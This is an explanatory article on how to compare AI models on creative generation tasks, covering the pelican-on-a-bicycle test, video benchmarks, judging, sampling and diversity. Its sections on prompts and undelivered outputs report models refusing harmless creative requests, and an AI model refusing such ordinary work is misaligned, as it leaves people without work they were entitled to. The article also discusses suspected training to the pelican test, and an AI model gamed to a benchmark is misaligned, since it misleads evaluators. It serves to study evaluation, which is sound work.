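# How to compare and judge AI models on creative generation tasks

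## Why creative generation tasks have no answer key

A creative generation benchmark asks AI models to make something, such as a film, a drawing, a 3D object or a game, and ranks the models by how good the results are. It differs from most other AI benchmarks in how the results are marked. In arithmetic, for example, the answer to 17 × 24 is 408, and a program can mark a million attempts in seconds. Code is nearly as easy to mark. Someone writes a unit test, a short program that runs the model's code on a known input and checks the output. A unit test for a sorting function checks whether it returns the list in order.

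A creative generation task is a request that many different outputs would satisfy, such as a pelican riding a bicycle, a castle made of blocks, or a one-minute film about volcanoes. An output is the one thing a model makes in response to one prompt. Two castles can differ in every block and both be good, so no stored castle can serve as the correct one. Researchers call a stored correct answer "ground truth", and Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that creative work has none for an evaluator to approximate. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-made films, has no reference film, so its judges can compare each film only with the written request.

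Only some parts of a creative request have right answers. A castle requested with four towers should have four, and a one-minute film should last a minute. But a castle with all its towers can still be ugly, and no program can settle that the way it settles a sum. The project page of AgenticVBench (2026), a test of film editing by AI, attributes this difference to the centuries people had spent building ways to check mathematics and code, which AI developers inherited. Film had no such methods, so the project had to start from 100 editing tasks that industry experts wrote.

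### What the models make

Some tests ask a language model for a picture in the form of code. The model can write an SVG file, which is text that lists shapes, positions and colours, and a web browser turns that list into a drawing. Real Python, a site that teaches programming, runs a similar test with a drawing tool in the Python language. It has given 27 models the same request, for a drawing of a python reading a book.

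AI models make video in two ways, which need to be judged differently. Models such as Google's Veo 3.1 generate the pixels of each frame directly from text or a starting image. The footage can look striking, but Diao and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee its formulas are exact or its charts correct. The other method uses an agent, a model that works through many steps on its own using software tools. The agent writes a program that draws every frame and synthesises the sound. *FrontierVideo* (2026) gives another advantage of this method, which is that the result stays editable. All the films in *VibeVideoBench* are made this way. They run from eight seconds to fifteen minutes, and an agent has one hour to deliver each, without an image or video generator.

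For 3D objects, *3DCodeBench* (2026) has models write scripts for Blender, a 3D modelling program. In MineBench, models design buildings in the style of the game Minecraft by giving the coordinates of the blocks, which can number in the thousands. A similar site, MC-Bench, has used prompts as short as "a hot dog". Websites and games are the most awkward outputs to compare, since a person has to click through or play them to see whether they work.

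### The pelican test

The best-known test of this kind began as a joke. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (25 October 2024), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported giving 16 language models the same prompt: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He chose it because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure no such file already existed for the models to be trained on. The drawings were crude. One by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had two circles and a triangle for the bicycle, a grey oval for the bird, and a beak like a banana.

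Willison (2025), in *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, describes drawing a pelican riding a bicycle as a hard but useful test. Most people cannot draw a bicycle from memory because they forget how the triangles of the frame fit together. Pelicans are also hard to draw, and their bodies are the wrong shape for riding a bicycle. Yet anyone can quickly see whether the drawing is good, even without knowing how to program.

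By November 2026, his blog had 161 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle” (2026), many of them published the day a new model came out. OpenAI put a pelican on a bicycle in a launch video for GPT-6 Astra, and Google demonstrated Gemini 4 Carbon with a browser game in which the player is a pelican cycling around the company's campus. This adds to a long-standing suspicion that companies train their models for the test.

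It is less certain how much a pelican drawing reveals about a model. Willison wrote in an April 2026 blog post that, for the first year and a half, more useful models mostly drew better pelicans. This was his impression, and he never computed a correlation, but he published the drawings, so others can judge for themselves. The pattern failed on the day he wrote the post, when a 21-gigabyte version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 running on his laptop drew a correct bicycle frame and Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7 botched it. He very much doubted that the laptop model was more capable.

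Five months later the test was informative again. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) compared drawings made at several effort settings. He found that GPT-6 Astra's drawing at its lowest setting, which cost under ten cents, beat every drawing by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The pelican test can therefore reveal a large gap between models, but it is a poor guide to a small one. Willison has since added a harder prompt, for an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York.

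### Judging without a key

Creative generation tasks have no answer key, so a person or an automated judge has to form an opinion of the output. In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Hopkins and colleagues had professional designers, developers and video editors compare four models' outputs for each prompt in pairs, which gave six choices per prompt from each person. In a scalar rating, a judge scores a single output on a fixed scale. The same professionals also rated every output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked.

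Judges usually find it easier to compare two outputs than to score one. A score of 8/10 means little without a fixed reference, as *UniCreative* (2026) observes about creative writing, and one judge's 8 may be another's 6. Choosing the better of two outputs doesn't require such a scale. But a comparison only ranks the outputs, and the better of two videos may still be bad, which is why *VibeVideoBench* also let annotators answer "both bad".

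A comparison is blind if the judge does not know which model made which output. Without blinding, a voter who expects a famous model to win can easily be swayed by that expectation. According to The Coding Love's *This site pits AIs against each other to build Minecraft models*, visitors to MC-Bench vote for the better build and learn the models' names only afterwards. Sites that gather such votes from the public and use them to rank models are called arenas.

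A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an output. Diao and colleagues wrote a rubric of about 54 yes-or-no checks for each film. For a film that recreates a level of Super Mario, one check is whether Mario visibly grows after he touches the mushroom. If he stays small, the film fails that check, no matter how good the rest looks.

An automatic judge is a program that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. Often it is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both pictures and text. For his 2025 talk, Willison had a cheap OpenAI model look at 500 pairs of pelicans and answer "left" or "right" with a reason, for a total of 18 cents. People cost far more and take far longer, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *CreativityPrism* that new models arrive nearly every week. But automatic judges only partly share human opinions. In *VibeVideoBench*, the averaged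 verdict of three judge panels matched people's on 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### How two screenshots can mislead

Most comparisons of creative models that people see are casual. Someone gives two video models the same prompt, such as "a couple dance a tango in a busy kitchen", and posts one screenshot from each clip side by side. The left picture looks like a photograph, with steam and warm light, and the right one looks like a slightly flat cartoon. People replying agree that the left model won. That verdict could be right, but four separate things could reverse it.

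The prompt never asked for a realistic kitchen, so a cartoon one answers it just as well. The people who marked it down were comparing it with what they had imagined. If the poster had mentioned that the clip was for a children's programme, the cartoon might well have won the vote. Models also find answers that nobody planned for. When asked to draw a bird riding a bicycle, which a bird cannot do, Claude 3.7 Sonnet once put one bicycle on top of another, and Willison thought it kind of worked. The usual remedy is to narrow the request. Diao and colleagues rewrote loose requests so that every fact, number and stage of the film was fixed and could be checked, and left the design to the agent. That makes the judging firmer, but it tests something a little different from what people really type.

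The second problem is that a screenshot leaves out nearly all of a clip. When both clips play, the photographic couple may just sway on the spot while the cartoon couple dance a tango. For The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), reporters asked the leading AI platforms for particular dances, and none of the videos showed the dance they had requested. That would have been hard to tell from a frame of someone in mid-step. A still drawing can hide the same sort of fault. Willison's *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) shows a very competent drawing of a pelican on a bicycle by GLM-5.1, but the bicycle warped as soon as the model animated it.

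Screenshots also don't capture sound. In *VibeVideoBench*, 48 of the 213 playable films that GPT-5.6 Sol delivered had no audio track. Few judges have time to watch everything properly. One full set of answers to the benchmark's 239 tasks runs to 11.1 hours, so nine systems would produce about a hundred hours of film if each delivered one for every task. Evaluators therefore look at samples and summaries, and the parts they skip can decide the result.

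Even people who watch both tango clips to the end with the sound on may disagree, because they like different things. Hopkins and colleagues describe an advertising image by the model Flux-2-Pro that one professional found "editorial and stylish" and another thought heavy and cheap-looking. Scores for its visual appeal ran from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale. The same group largely agreed about a second image, which GPT-Image-1.5 made for the same prompt. So the verdict on the tango clips can depend on who happens to reply.

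Better models do not necessarily make judging easier. The study measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. For landing pages, agreement fell from 0.484 when the professionals judged early ideas to 0.333 when they judged near-finished work. By then every model's page functioned acceptably, and people fell back on personal preference. For advertising images, agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.549 as the judges turned to faults they could all see, such as bad typography. These figures are rough because each type of work had only five evaluators, but it is plausible that people agree about mistakes and differ on taste once the mistakes are gone.

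The last difficulty is that outputs vary by chance. A generative model picks at random among likely continuations, so the same prompt gives a different output each time, and one output is only a sample of what the model can make. After Willison praised the Qwen pelican, a reader on the forum Hacker News (2026) ran the same model on the same prompt and got a different picture, with a sun in the sky and a green line instead of thick grass. A run can also produce nothing. When Willison ran Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, it used 128,000 tokens, the small units of text that models work in, thinking about its pelican and never produced a drawing.

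Readers can't tell whether the person who posted the tango screenshots ran each model once or ran the left one ten times and kept the best result. Build Arena, where models design machines for a physics simulator, samples every model 64 times on every task to reduce the effect of luck. Hopkins and colleagues list the lack of repeated sampling among the limits of their study. Diao and colleagues scored one run per system and task, which is easier to defend with 239 tasks because luck partly evens out over that many films, but not over two screenshots.

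## Choosing the prompts and the outputs to compare

Whoever posted the two tango clips had decided, before anyone replied, what to ask for, how many times to ask, which clip to keep and which settings to use. Someone building a benchmark makes the same choices for hundreds of prompts, and any of these choices can change which model wins.

### Vague prompts and detailed ones

A vague prompt leaves most decisions to the model. If the prompt is "a film about volcanoes", the model has to choose the volcano, the camera angles and the mood, so judges score its ideas along with its execution. A detailed prompt specifies these choices and mostly tests whether the model can follow instructions.

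The amount of detail in a prompt can greatly change the gap between two models. *Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark of visual metaphors, tested five image models on two versions of each request, one giving only the idea to express and the other describing the picture. Given only the idea, GPT Image 1.5 scored 4.30 and the open-source Z-Image scored 3.21. Given the full description, they scored 4.24 and 3.90, so the gap shrank by about two-thirds. Z-Image could draw a metaphor reasonably well from a description, but it was much worse at working out what the metaphor should look like. A benchmark with only detailed prompts would have missed most of this difference.

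More detail in a prompt helps less when the model lacks the knowledge it needs. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) prompted video models to show 50 tourist attractions, using a single sentence and then several sentences for each. The longer prompts brought the videos only slightly to moderately closer to a reference picture of each place.

Adding detail to a prompt also makes a model's outputs more alike, since fewer pictures fit the description. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) measured this with 13 series of image prompts, in which each prompt was more specific than the last. Prompts that ruled out more pictures produced less varied outputs.

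Some prompts are too vague for a model to attempt. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested models on designing interactive stories. Some tasks gave part of a design and expected the model to make up the rest. Several models wouldn't do this. In a typical reply, the model declined to invent details about a character's childhood fear of bananas. Scores stayed very low until the researchers rewrote the prompts to tell the model that it was a narrative designer inventing content. They recorded these changes on the page for each run, which matters because the rewritten prompts make the task easier.

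They also tightened a request for a game in which a hero meets magical creatures and becomes a farmer. The new version asks for a game that runs in a browser from a single file and uses a supplied library of artwork. This makes the games easier to compare, but the task now also tests whether a model follows several technical instructions.

Benchmark builders often remove extreme prompts. *VideoScore2* (2025), a project on scoring generated video, kept only prompts of 15 to 100 words, then used a language model to discard those that were vague, described no motion or contained more than three actions.

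Prompts that ask for too much can be informative, because they show what a model drops when it can't do everything. 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), a test on a Chinese business news site, gave two video models the same script for a 15-second film in one continuous shot. A fox runs through a natural history museum at midnight and touches its nose to a tyrannosaur skeleton that is waking up. MiniMax H3 kept the museum consistent and made it look cinematic, but skipped most of the camera directions. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 followed the directions but muddled the museum's layout. A prompt with no camera directions would have hidden this difference, which matters to users because someone who wants a good-looking clip would probably choose H3, while a director with a storyboard would choose Seedance.

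Some checklists have become too easy. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 160 open-ended briefs for web pages, such as dashboards and settings screens, and checked each design against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Every model met more than 90% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 99.2%, slightly more than the human designers' 98.0%. The models differed far more in the decisions that the briefs left open.

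### Giving every model the same conditions

Sending every model the same words can be difficult because models accept different requests. *Faithful Where You Look* (2026), a study of invented text in AI video, compared models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Google. The ByteDance and Alibaba models made five-second clips, but Google's Veo 3.1 Fast made eight-second ones. The researchers therefore rewrote the timeline in each Veo prompt, stretching the opening view, the slow push-in and the final still frame to fill the longer clip, and left the other wording unchanged.

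The app used to run a model can also affect the result. The 虎嗅网 testers ran Seedance through a ByteDance app that offered output at 720p, while H3 had different output settings. They warned readers not to attribute all of the difference in sharpness to the models.

Language models that draw or write code have another important setting, reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before answering. Rusia and colleagues ran each model at its highest level, except for Claude Opus 5.5, which ran out of time at that level. The highest levels still differed widely in cost and time. The median design by Claude Fable 5.1 cost $5.33 and took 13.9 minutes, while the median design by Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.12 and took less than a minute. An evaluator could instead give every model the same budget, to measure value for money rather than the best possible result. Either choice is defensible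 if the evaluator reports the settings and costs next to the scores.

More effort doesn't reliably give a better drawing, either. In *242 posts tagged “llm-release”*, Willison (2026) describes running Meta's small model Muse Ember at all six of its effort levels. The pelicans didn't consistently improve as the level rose, and the "high" setting didn't return a complete drawing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drew a good pelican at its second-highest level in 41 seconds, for 5.74 cents. At its highest level, it used $1.28 worth of tokens and drew nothing. A benchmark that tries only one setting may therefore test a model at its worst setting.

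Evaluators can also set the wrong reasoning level without noticing. Koenitz and colleagues found that some models don't reason at all unless the request sets a level. Services that offer many companies' models through one connection often support only some of the levels, or none.

### How many samples, and which one to keep

Since outputs vary by chance, an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more prompts and more samples of each prompt. Suppose that the gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt with variance A, and from one attempt to the next with variance B. (Variance is a measure of spread.) With P prompts and S samples of each, the variance of the average gap is:

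A/P + B/(P × S)

Extra samples per prompt reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. If A and B are both 1, the variance is 0.11 with 10 prompts and 10 samples each, but 0.02 with 100 prompts and one sample each, for the same number of outputs.

Ten drawings of one prompt are not independent results. *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?* (2026) compared two ways of starting a video model, with five videos for each of 100 prompts. It averaged the five scores for each prompt before the analysis, so the data counted as 100 results instead of 500.

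With enough prompts, random variation between outputs has little effect on a model's average score. *VisualPrompter* (2025) repeated a test of over a thousand image prompts with five different random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices, and the average scores hardly changed. This doesn't mean that scores will be stable in a test with only a dozen prompts, or on any one prompt.

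Evaluators who make several samples have to decide which ones count. Picking the best favours models whose results vary a lot. If a model draws a good bicycle one time in ten, its first attempt will usually be bad, but the best of ten attempts will be good 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). When Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Willison ran it at five effort levels, showed the best pelican and linked to the others.

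Judging each model by its best output makes sense if that matches how people work, since many people generate several pictures and keep one. Every model then needs the same number of attempts. If people don't work that way, it's simplest to score either the first output or all of them. *Images Talk Back* (2026), which compares methods of steering image models, used 553 prompts with six seeds each on one of its benchmarks and scored all 3,318 pictures for each method.

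### The pelican experiment

One weakness of a famous prompt is that companies can train their models on it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argued that any company doing so would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would try other creatures on other vehicles, and those drawings would look notably worse. He made only occasional spot checks, but *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, July 2026) made the comparison systematically.

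Castillo combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). That gave 48 prompts, which he worded almost exactly like Willison's. Seven models each drew every combination three times, for 1,008 drawings in total. Four of the models were American (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max). An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated every drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

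The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations of animal and vehicle. Pelicans ranked sixth among the eight animals, and bicycles ranked fifth among the six vehicles. This makes heavy training on the famous prompt look unlikely, but it isn't strong evidence, because pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw. Training could have turned a terrible pelican into a mediocre one that still ranked below the cats.

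To allow for difficulty, Castillo used a regression, a statistical method that splits each score into parts and estimates their sizes. His model of a score was roughly this:

score = the model's general skill + the difficulty of the combination + the model's boost on pelicans + its boost on bicycles + its extra boost on pelicans riding bicycles

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the seven models average 3.0 on pelicans riding bicycles, and one of them usually scores 0.3 above the average, so it should get about 3.3. If it gets 3.9, but its pelicans on other vehicles and its other animals on bicycles are no better than expected, the extra 0.6 is its boost on the famous prompt. This would suggest that the company had trained for that prompt.

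No model had a significant boost on that combination. The largest was GLM-5.2's, at 0.35 points, with a p-value of 0.12, so if there were no real boost, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The boosts on pelicans in general ran from −0.11 to +0.14, and none came close to significance. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash's boost on bicycles, at 0.27, had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Castillo ran 21 tests, and chance alone should produce about one such result in that many.

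The estimates are imprecise, though, with confidence intervals (the ranges of true values that fit the data reasonably well) extending about 0.6 points either way on average. If a company had gained a few tenths of a point by training on pelicans, the experiment would probably have missed it. Each model drew only three pelicans on bicycles, since the whole budget was about $80.

Every score also came from one judge, Luna. Castillo did little to align it with human opinion and didn't check whether it would give a drawing the same score twice. He accepts that the numbers mean little if the judge is unreliable. Luna also comes from the same family as one contestant, GPT-5.6 Terra, but this is less of a problem because a bias toward Terra's style would raise Terra's scores on all 48 combinations, and the regression would count the increase as general skill.

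For the same reason, the experiment can't detect training on drawings in general. If a company trains a model on thousands of SVG files, its drawings of every combination improve, and the model looks the same as one that is good at drawing. Castillo thinks this is the more plausible explanation, and notes that Google works openly on SVG quality. The regression would also miss a boost on the pelican on a bicycle that all seven models shared, because it measures each model against their average and would treat the pelican as an easier combination. The pelican's low raw ranking is the only evidence against a shared boost.

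Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because 81% of all the bicycle drawings did too. Antelopes and pelicans on scooters faced right in 20 drawings out of 21. One of his prompts was faulty because models often took "plane" to mean a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it. In 25 of the 168 plane drawings, the software that listed each picture's contents found no vehicle. "Airplane" would have been a better choice.

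Willison (2026) called the experiment an "excellent piece of work" and his own benchmark "deeply unscientific". The results make crude cheating by these seven models unlikely, but they don't rule out a small boost.

### When a model delivers nothing

An output is undelivered when a model refuses or fails, leaving nothing to judge. When a model returned no drawing or a broken one, Castillo asked again until he got a valid one. He needed only 11 retries for 1,008 drawings, so this hardly affected the results, but in other tests retrying can determine the ranking.

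Models can refuse harmless prompts. GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital, and Claude Fable 5 rejected four of Koenitz and colleagues' story prompts as dangerous "cyber content". Some refusals disappeared on a second attempt, and others only after the researchers added that the content was fictitious. On the tasks that asked for a complete interactive story, Claude Sonnet 5 used up its token allowance on thinking and finished only when the researchers lowered its reasoning effort.

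The evaluator then has to decide how to score a missing output. Suppose two video models get the same ten prompts. Model A produces all ten videos, with an average score of 70. Model B refuses two hard prompts and averages 80 on the other eight. Model A averaged only 40 on the two prompts that B refused.

| Treatment of the two missing videos | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as zero | 70 | 64 | A |
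| Leave them out of B's average | 70 | 80 | B, by 10 points |
| Compare only the eight prompts that both models answered | 77.5 | 80 | B, by 2.5 points |

Scoring refusals as zero makes sense for a customer who needs a video for every prompt. For someone asking how good the videos look, zeros mix up the quality of the model with the strictness of its filter. But leaving refusals out means that B isn't scored on the hard prompts it refused, which makes its lead look four times as big as it is on the prompts that both models answered.

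SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, ranks models that turn a still picture into a video, for example. In its October 2026 table, MiniMax H3 came first among Chinese models with 71.46 points, according to 快科技's news report *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). Alibaba's Wan 3.0 scored 66.63, and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored 64.63. But according to a note under the table, Seedance 2.5, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6 got zero on some tasks because limits on showing real people, limits on length and content checks kept them from producing videos.

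A few zeros would be enough to change the order. If 3% of Seedance's tasks scored zero, spread evenly across the two halves of the test, its average over the videos it delivered would be 64.63 ÷ 0.97, or 66.63, level with Wan 3.0. If the share were about 10%, Seedance would match MiniMax H3. Without the number of zeros, readers can't tell how much of Seedance's lower score comes from worse videos and how much from stricter rules.

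In an extreme case, a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts in *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), which tested 25 models on logic puzzles hidden in old documents. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered, but its score over all 600 attempts was 0.023, the lowest of any model. Eisner marked such scores as lower bounds and printed the number of answers beside each one. Refusals also depended on how the puzzles were written. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in formal notation but accepted some of those in prose, so the choice of wording would have changed its rank.

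Evaluators of creative models could publish the share of prompts each model answered, its score with unanswered prompts counted as zero, and its score on the prompts that every model answered. They could also allow retries, as long as every model gets the same number.

### Whether a model makes the same thing every time

A single output per prompt can't show how varied a model's outputs are. For example, two models asked for a bakery logo might both return neat drawings of a wheat sheaf that judges rate equally. Over nine more attempts, one model might draw a rolling pin, an oven and other things, while the other draws only wheat sheaves. A designer looking for ideas would much prefer the first model, but a benchmark that compares one logo from each would score them as tied.

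The essayist Gwern argues in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that this is a serious gap. Language models often suffer from mode collapse, giving nearly the same answer over and over. Benchmarks don't penalize this because they score each output in isolation, which favors whatever pleases the most people. A rhyming poem with a tidy moral may win a vote between two poems, but a reader who has seen fifty like it will be tired of it. Gwern thinks the problem is fairly easy to fix. The music service Suno, for example, improved its songs by switching to a language model trained for lyrics. He thinks AI companies lack a reason to care, and that a benchmark measuring variety could provide one.

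Several of the tests he proposes need no human judges. In the Telephone Game, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary, and so on. The score is the number of rounds before two successive stories are the same. In another test, the model gets a shuffled set of story fragments, picks a few and writes a story from them. A poor model picks the same few every time, so the score includes the number of different selections it makes.

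When Gwern wrote the essay, he couldn't think of any benchmark that did this. Researchers have since built several. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied answers, while Grok 3 Beta and two of Meta's Llama models tended to repeat themselves. Another benchmark, Hivemind, measures the variety of answers to open-ended questions that people had asked ChatGPT. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that more capable models tend to score lower on Hivemind. The correlation between Hivemind scores and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.59.

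Rusia and colleagues looked for repetition across different prompts. They paired briefs that asked for the same kind of page, such as account settings, for different products. A program scored how different a model's two designs were, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. On these pairs, the models averaged 0.581 and human designers averaged 0.902. Two designs by the same model for unrelated tasks averaged 0.811, so the models can vary their layouts, but they mostly reuse one when only the product changes.

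On 100 pairs that people had labelled, the program rated a distinct pair above a repetitive one about 85% of the time. The human designers adapted published designs from inspiration libraries, so the comparison is with designers who had examples in front of them.

GPT-6 Astra's pages differed most from those that other companies' models made from the same brief, but its own paired designs were the most alike of any model's, at 0.472. A test with a single brief would have shown only how much it differed from other models. Even in the full benchmark, Astra has the highest overall score, partly because the variety formula weights differences from other models at 0.9 and differences between a model's own designs at only 0.1.

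Variety is only useful among good outputs. *VIF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well image models follow visual instructions, measured how much pictures generated from the same request differed. For Google's Nano Banana Pro, variety rose from 0.078 with one instruction to 0.216 with four, while the average quality score fell from 7.74 to 6.48. The pictures probably varied more because the model broke different instructions each time. NoveltyBench, which tests variety in language models, guards against rewarding this kind of variety by giving credit only for answers that are both good and different from earlier ones.

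## Comparing long videos

A judge can replay two five-second clips until one looks better, but this is impractical for videos that last minutes. Playing long videos side by side divides the judge's attention, and nobody can follow two soundtracks at once, so Diao and colleagues played both videos in sync and let annotators choose which one to hear. If the videos play one after the other, the judge has to compare the second with a memory of the first.

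Memory also matters within a single video. Suppose a ten-scene film follows a lighthouse keeper whose beard is grey in the second scene and red in the ninth. Both scenes look fine on their own, so only a judge who remembers the second will notice the mistake. Judges also need to remember earlier scenes to notice that a story is told in the wrong order, or that a broken window is later whole again. Other flaws are easy to miss because they are brief. If the keeper's hand melts for four seconds in a five-minute film, a judge who glances away at that moment will miss it.

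Judges probably also remember the end of a film better than the beginning, so a film that starts badly and ends well might beat one that does the reverse, even if both contain the same amount of bad footage. This could especially distort comparisons of AI videos, which often get worse as they go on. Many models make a long video in short chunks, each continuing from the ones before it, so small errors build up. Researchers call this gradual decay "drift". *LongForcing* (2026), a paper on training video models to resist drift, describes colours becoming oversaturated and objects losing their identity.

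### The cost of watching

In *OmniMem*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a new way for a video model to look back at what it has already generated with two earlier methods, LongLive and MemFlow. Each method made a one-minute video from each of 50 scripts, whose instructions changed every ten seconds. Fifteen people watched all 50 sets of three videos and picked the best one in each.

That comes to 2.5 hours of viewing per person and 37.5 hours for the whole group if nobody replayed anything. With ten-minute videos, the same study would take 25 hours per person and 375 hours in all.

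Choosing the best of three took less viewing time than comparing every pair would have. With k videos of L minutes per prompt, a judge who watches each video once spends k × L minutes. A judge who compares every pair spends k × (k − 1) × L minutes, because each video appears in k − 1 pairs. For three one-minute videos, that is three minutes versus six. For nine, it is nine minutes versus 72, or 7.5 hours versus 60 over 50 prompts. However, picking only a winner doesn't record which video came second.

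With short clips, comparing every pair is practical. The human study in *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video models, covered six models and 50 prompts, which makes 750 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, one person could judge them all in about two hours. If each video lasted five minutes, the same pairs would take more than 60 hours, even with both videos playing at once.

Studies of longer or more complicated videos tend to be small. *LongForcing* used 20 people and 20 cases. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 243 judgements from 12 people. In its benchmark, Video2World, an agent gets a video of a robot or person handling objects and has to rebuild the scene as a working simulation. The study compared nine AI systems and a reference that people had helped to build. That makes 45 possible pairs, with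 only about five judgements for each, which is enough to tell a very good system from a very bad one but not to separate systems of similar quality.

### Getting people to watch properly

Most of these studies hide the models' names and shuffle the videos. In *WorldJen*, the software randomly chooses which video goes on the left for each pair. This prevents some bias, but it doesn't help judges notice inconsistencies, such as a character's beard changing during a video.

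Asking separate questions helps more. Zhao and colleagues asked their 15 judges which video best followed the script, which had the best overall quality, and which was most consistent over the whole minute. For consistency, judges had to consider whether the subject, scene layout and visual style stayed the same, including when a subject came back after a long absence. This wording directs judges to the faults they are most likely to overlook.

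OmniMem won all three questions, with 60.8% of the choices for following the script, 65.7% for overall quality and 56.1% for consistency. The order of the other two methods depended on the question. MemFlow beat LongLive on overall quality, by 21.9% to 12.4%, but LongLive beat MemFlow on consistency, by 25.9% to 18.0%. This is likely because LongLive keeps some early frames as a permanent reference, which preserves a character's appearance but often makes the video repeat itself. A study that asked only about overall quality would have missed LongLive's advantage in consistency.

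Asking judges about several qualities doesn't always produce a separate judgement of each. *LongForcing* compared two versions of a model, one trained on stretches of about five seconds and the other on stretches of about 20 seconds. Judges saw them in pairs, with ties allowed. They preferred the second version for visual quality in 71.2% of judgements, for coherence over time in 67.0%, for natural motion in 64.8% and overall in 72.0%. The second version may have been better in every way by about the same amount, or the judges may have formed one general impression and repeated it four times. The results are consistent with both explanations.

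None of this works if people vote without watching the videos. Researchers who study video streaming quality faced this problem years ago. *Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality* (2018) showed the rating scale only after each video had finished and disappeared. *SENSEI* (2020), which adapts streaming to what viewers notice, rejected all the ratings of anyone who didn't play a video to the end, and didn't pay them. It also included a flawless copy of each video and rejected anyone who rated a worse version above it. *WorldJen* uses a milder rule, unlocking the voting buttons after ten seconds, which is long enough for each clip to play through at least once.

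Long videos need a stricter viewing rule, but a percentage can be misleading. If judges must play 90% of each video, they can skip six seconds of a one-minute clip, which hardly matters, but two minutes of a 20-minute film, which could be a whole scene. A player can also record only that a video ran, and the judge may have been looking at another window.

### Damaging real videos on purpose

Without an answer key, it is hard to say whether a judge has chosen the better video. In *SLVMEval*, Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026) solved this by using real videos made by people. They damaged a copy of each video, usually in five randomly chosen clips, and asked judges to compare the copy with the original, which is the right answer. The videos lasted 19 minutes on average, and the longest ran for nearly three hours.

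Each video came with a prompt that described every clip and averaged about 58,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 words. The researchers damaged the videos in ten ways. Some of the damage, such as lower resolution, is visible in a single frame. Other damage can be seen only by comparing the video with the prompt or following it over time.

The table shows how often people and OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the original. Guessing would give 50%.

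| Damage to the copy | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 96.5% | 90.1% |
| Lower resolution | 91.8% | 85.8% |
| Changed style, such as an oil painting | 95.2% | 88.9% |
| Replaced backgrounds | 95.0% | 98.9% |
| Changed colours of objects | 96.8% | 84.3% |
| Erased objects | 86.6% | 72.0% |
| Swapped left and right | 88.2% | 59.7% |
| Removed clips | 84.7% | 51.3% |
| Moved clips out of order | 86.6% | 50.3% |
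| Froze the motion | 95.9% | 35.3% |

People were right between 84.7% and 96.8% of the time. Matsuda and colleagues also tested a smaller GPT-5 model, the open model Qwen3-VL and two older scoring programs. People did better than every automatic system on nine of the ten kinds of damage. GPT-5 did better than people on the tenth, replaced backgrounds.

The people had some help, however, because the test contains only damage that people can see. Five crowd workers checked each pair, and the researchers dropped it if any worker thought the damage had failed completely, or if "clearly succeeded" had no clear lead over "partly succeeded". That left 2,472 of the 4,239 pairs. The workers also knew which kind of damage to look for. Someone comparing two AI films has no such hint and would probably miss more.

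The workers probably didn't watch everything, either. The project paid 408,520 yen for 3,793 tasks, or about 108 yen for each pair of videos. At Japan's minimum wage of a little over 1,000 yen an hour, that covers about six minutes of work, but an average pair lasts 38 minutes. The video players had a seek bar, so workers who knew they were looking for, say, an oil-painting effect could find it quickly by skipping. This may be why they did worst on removed clips, which are the hardest to find that way.

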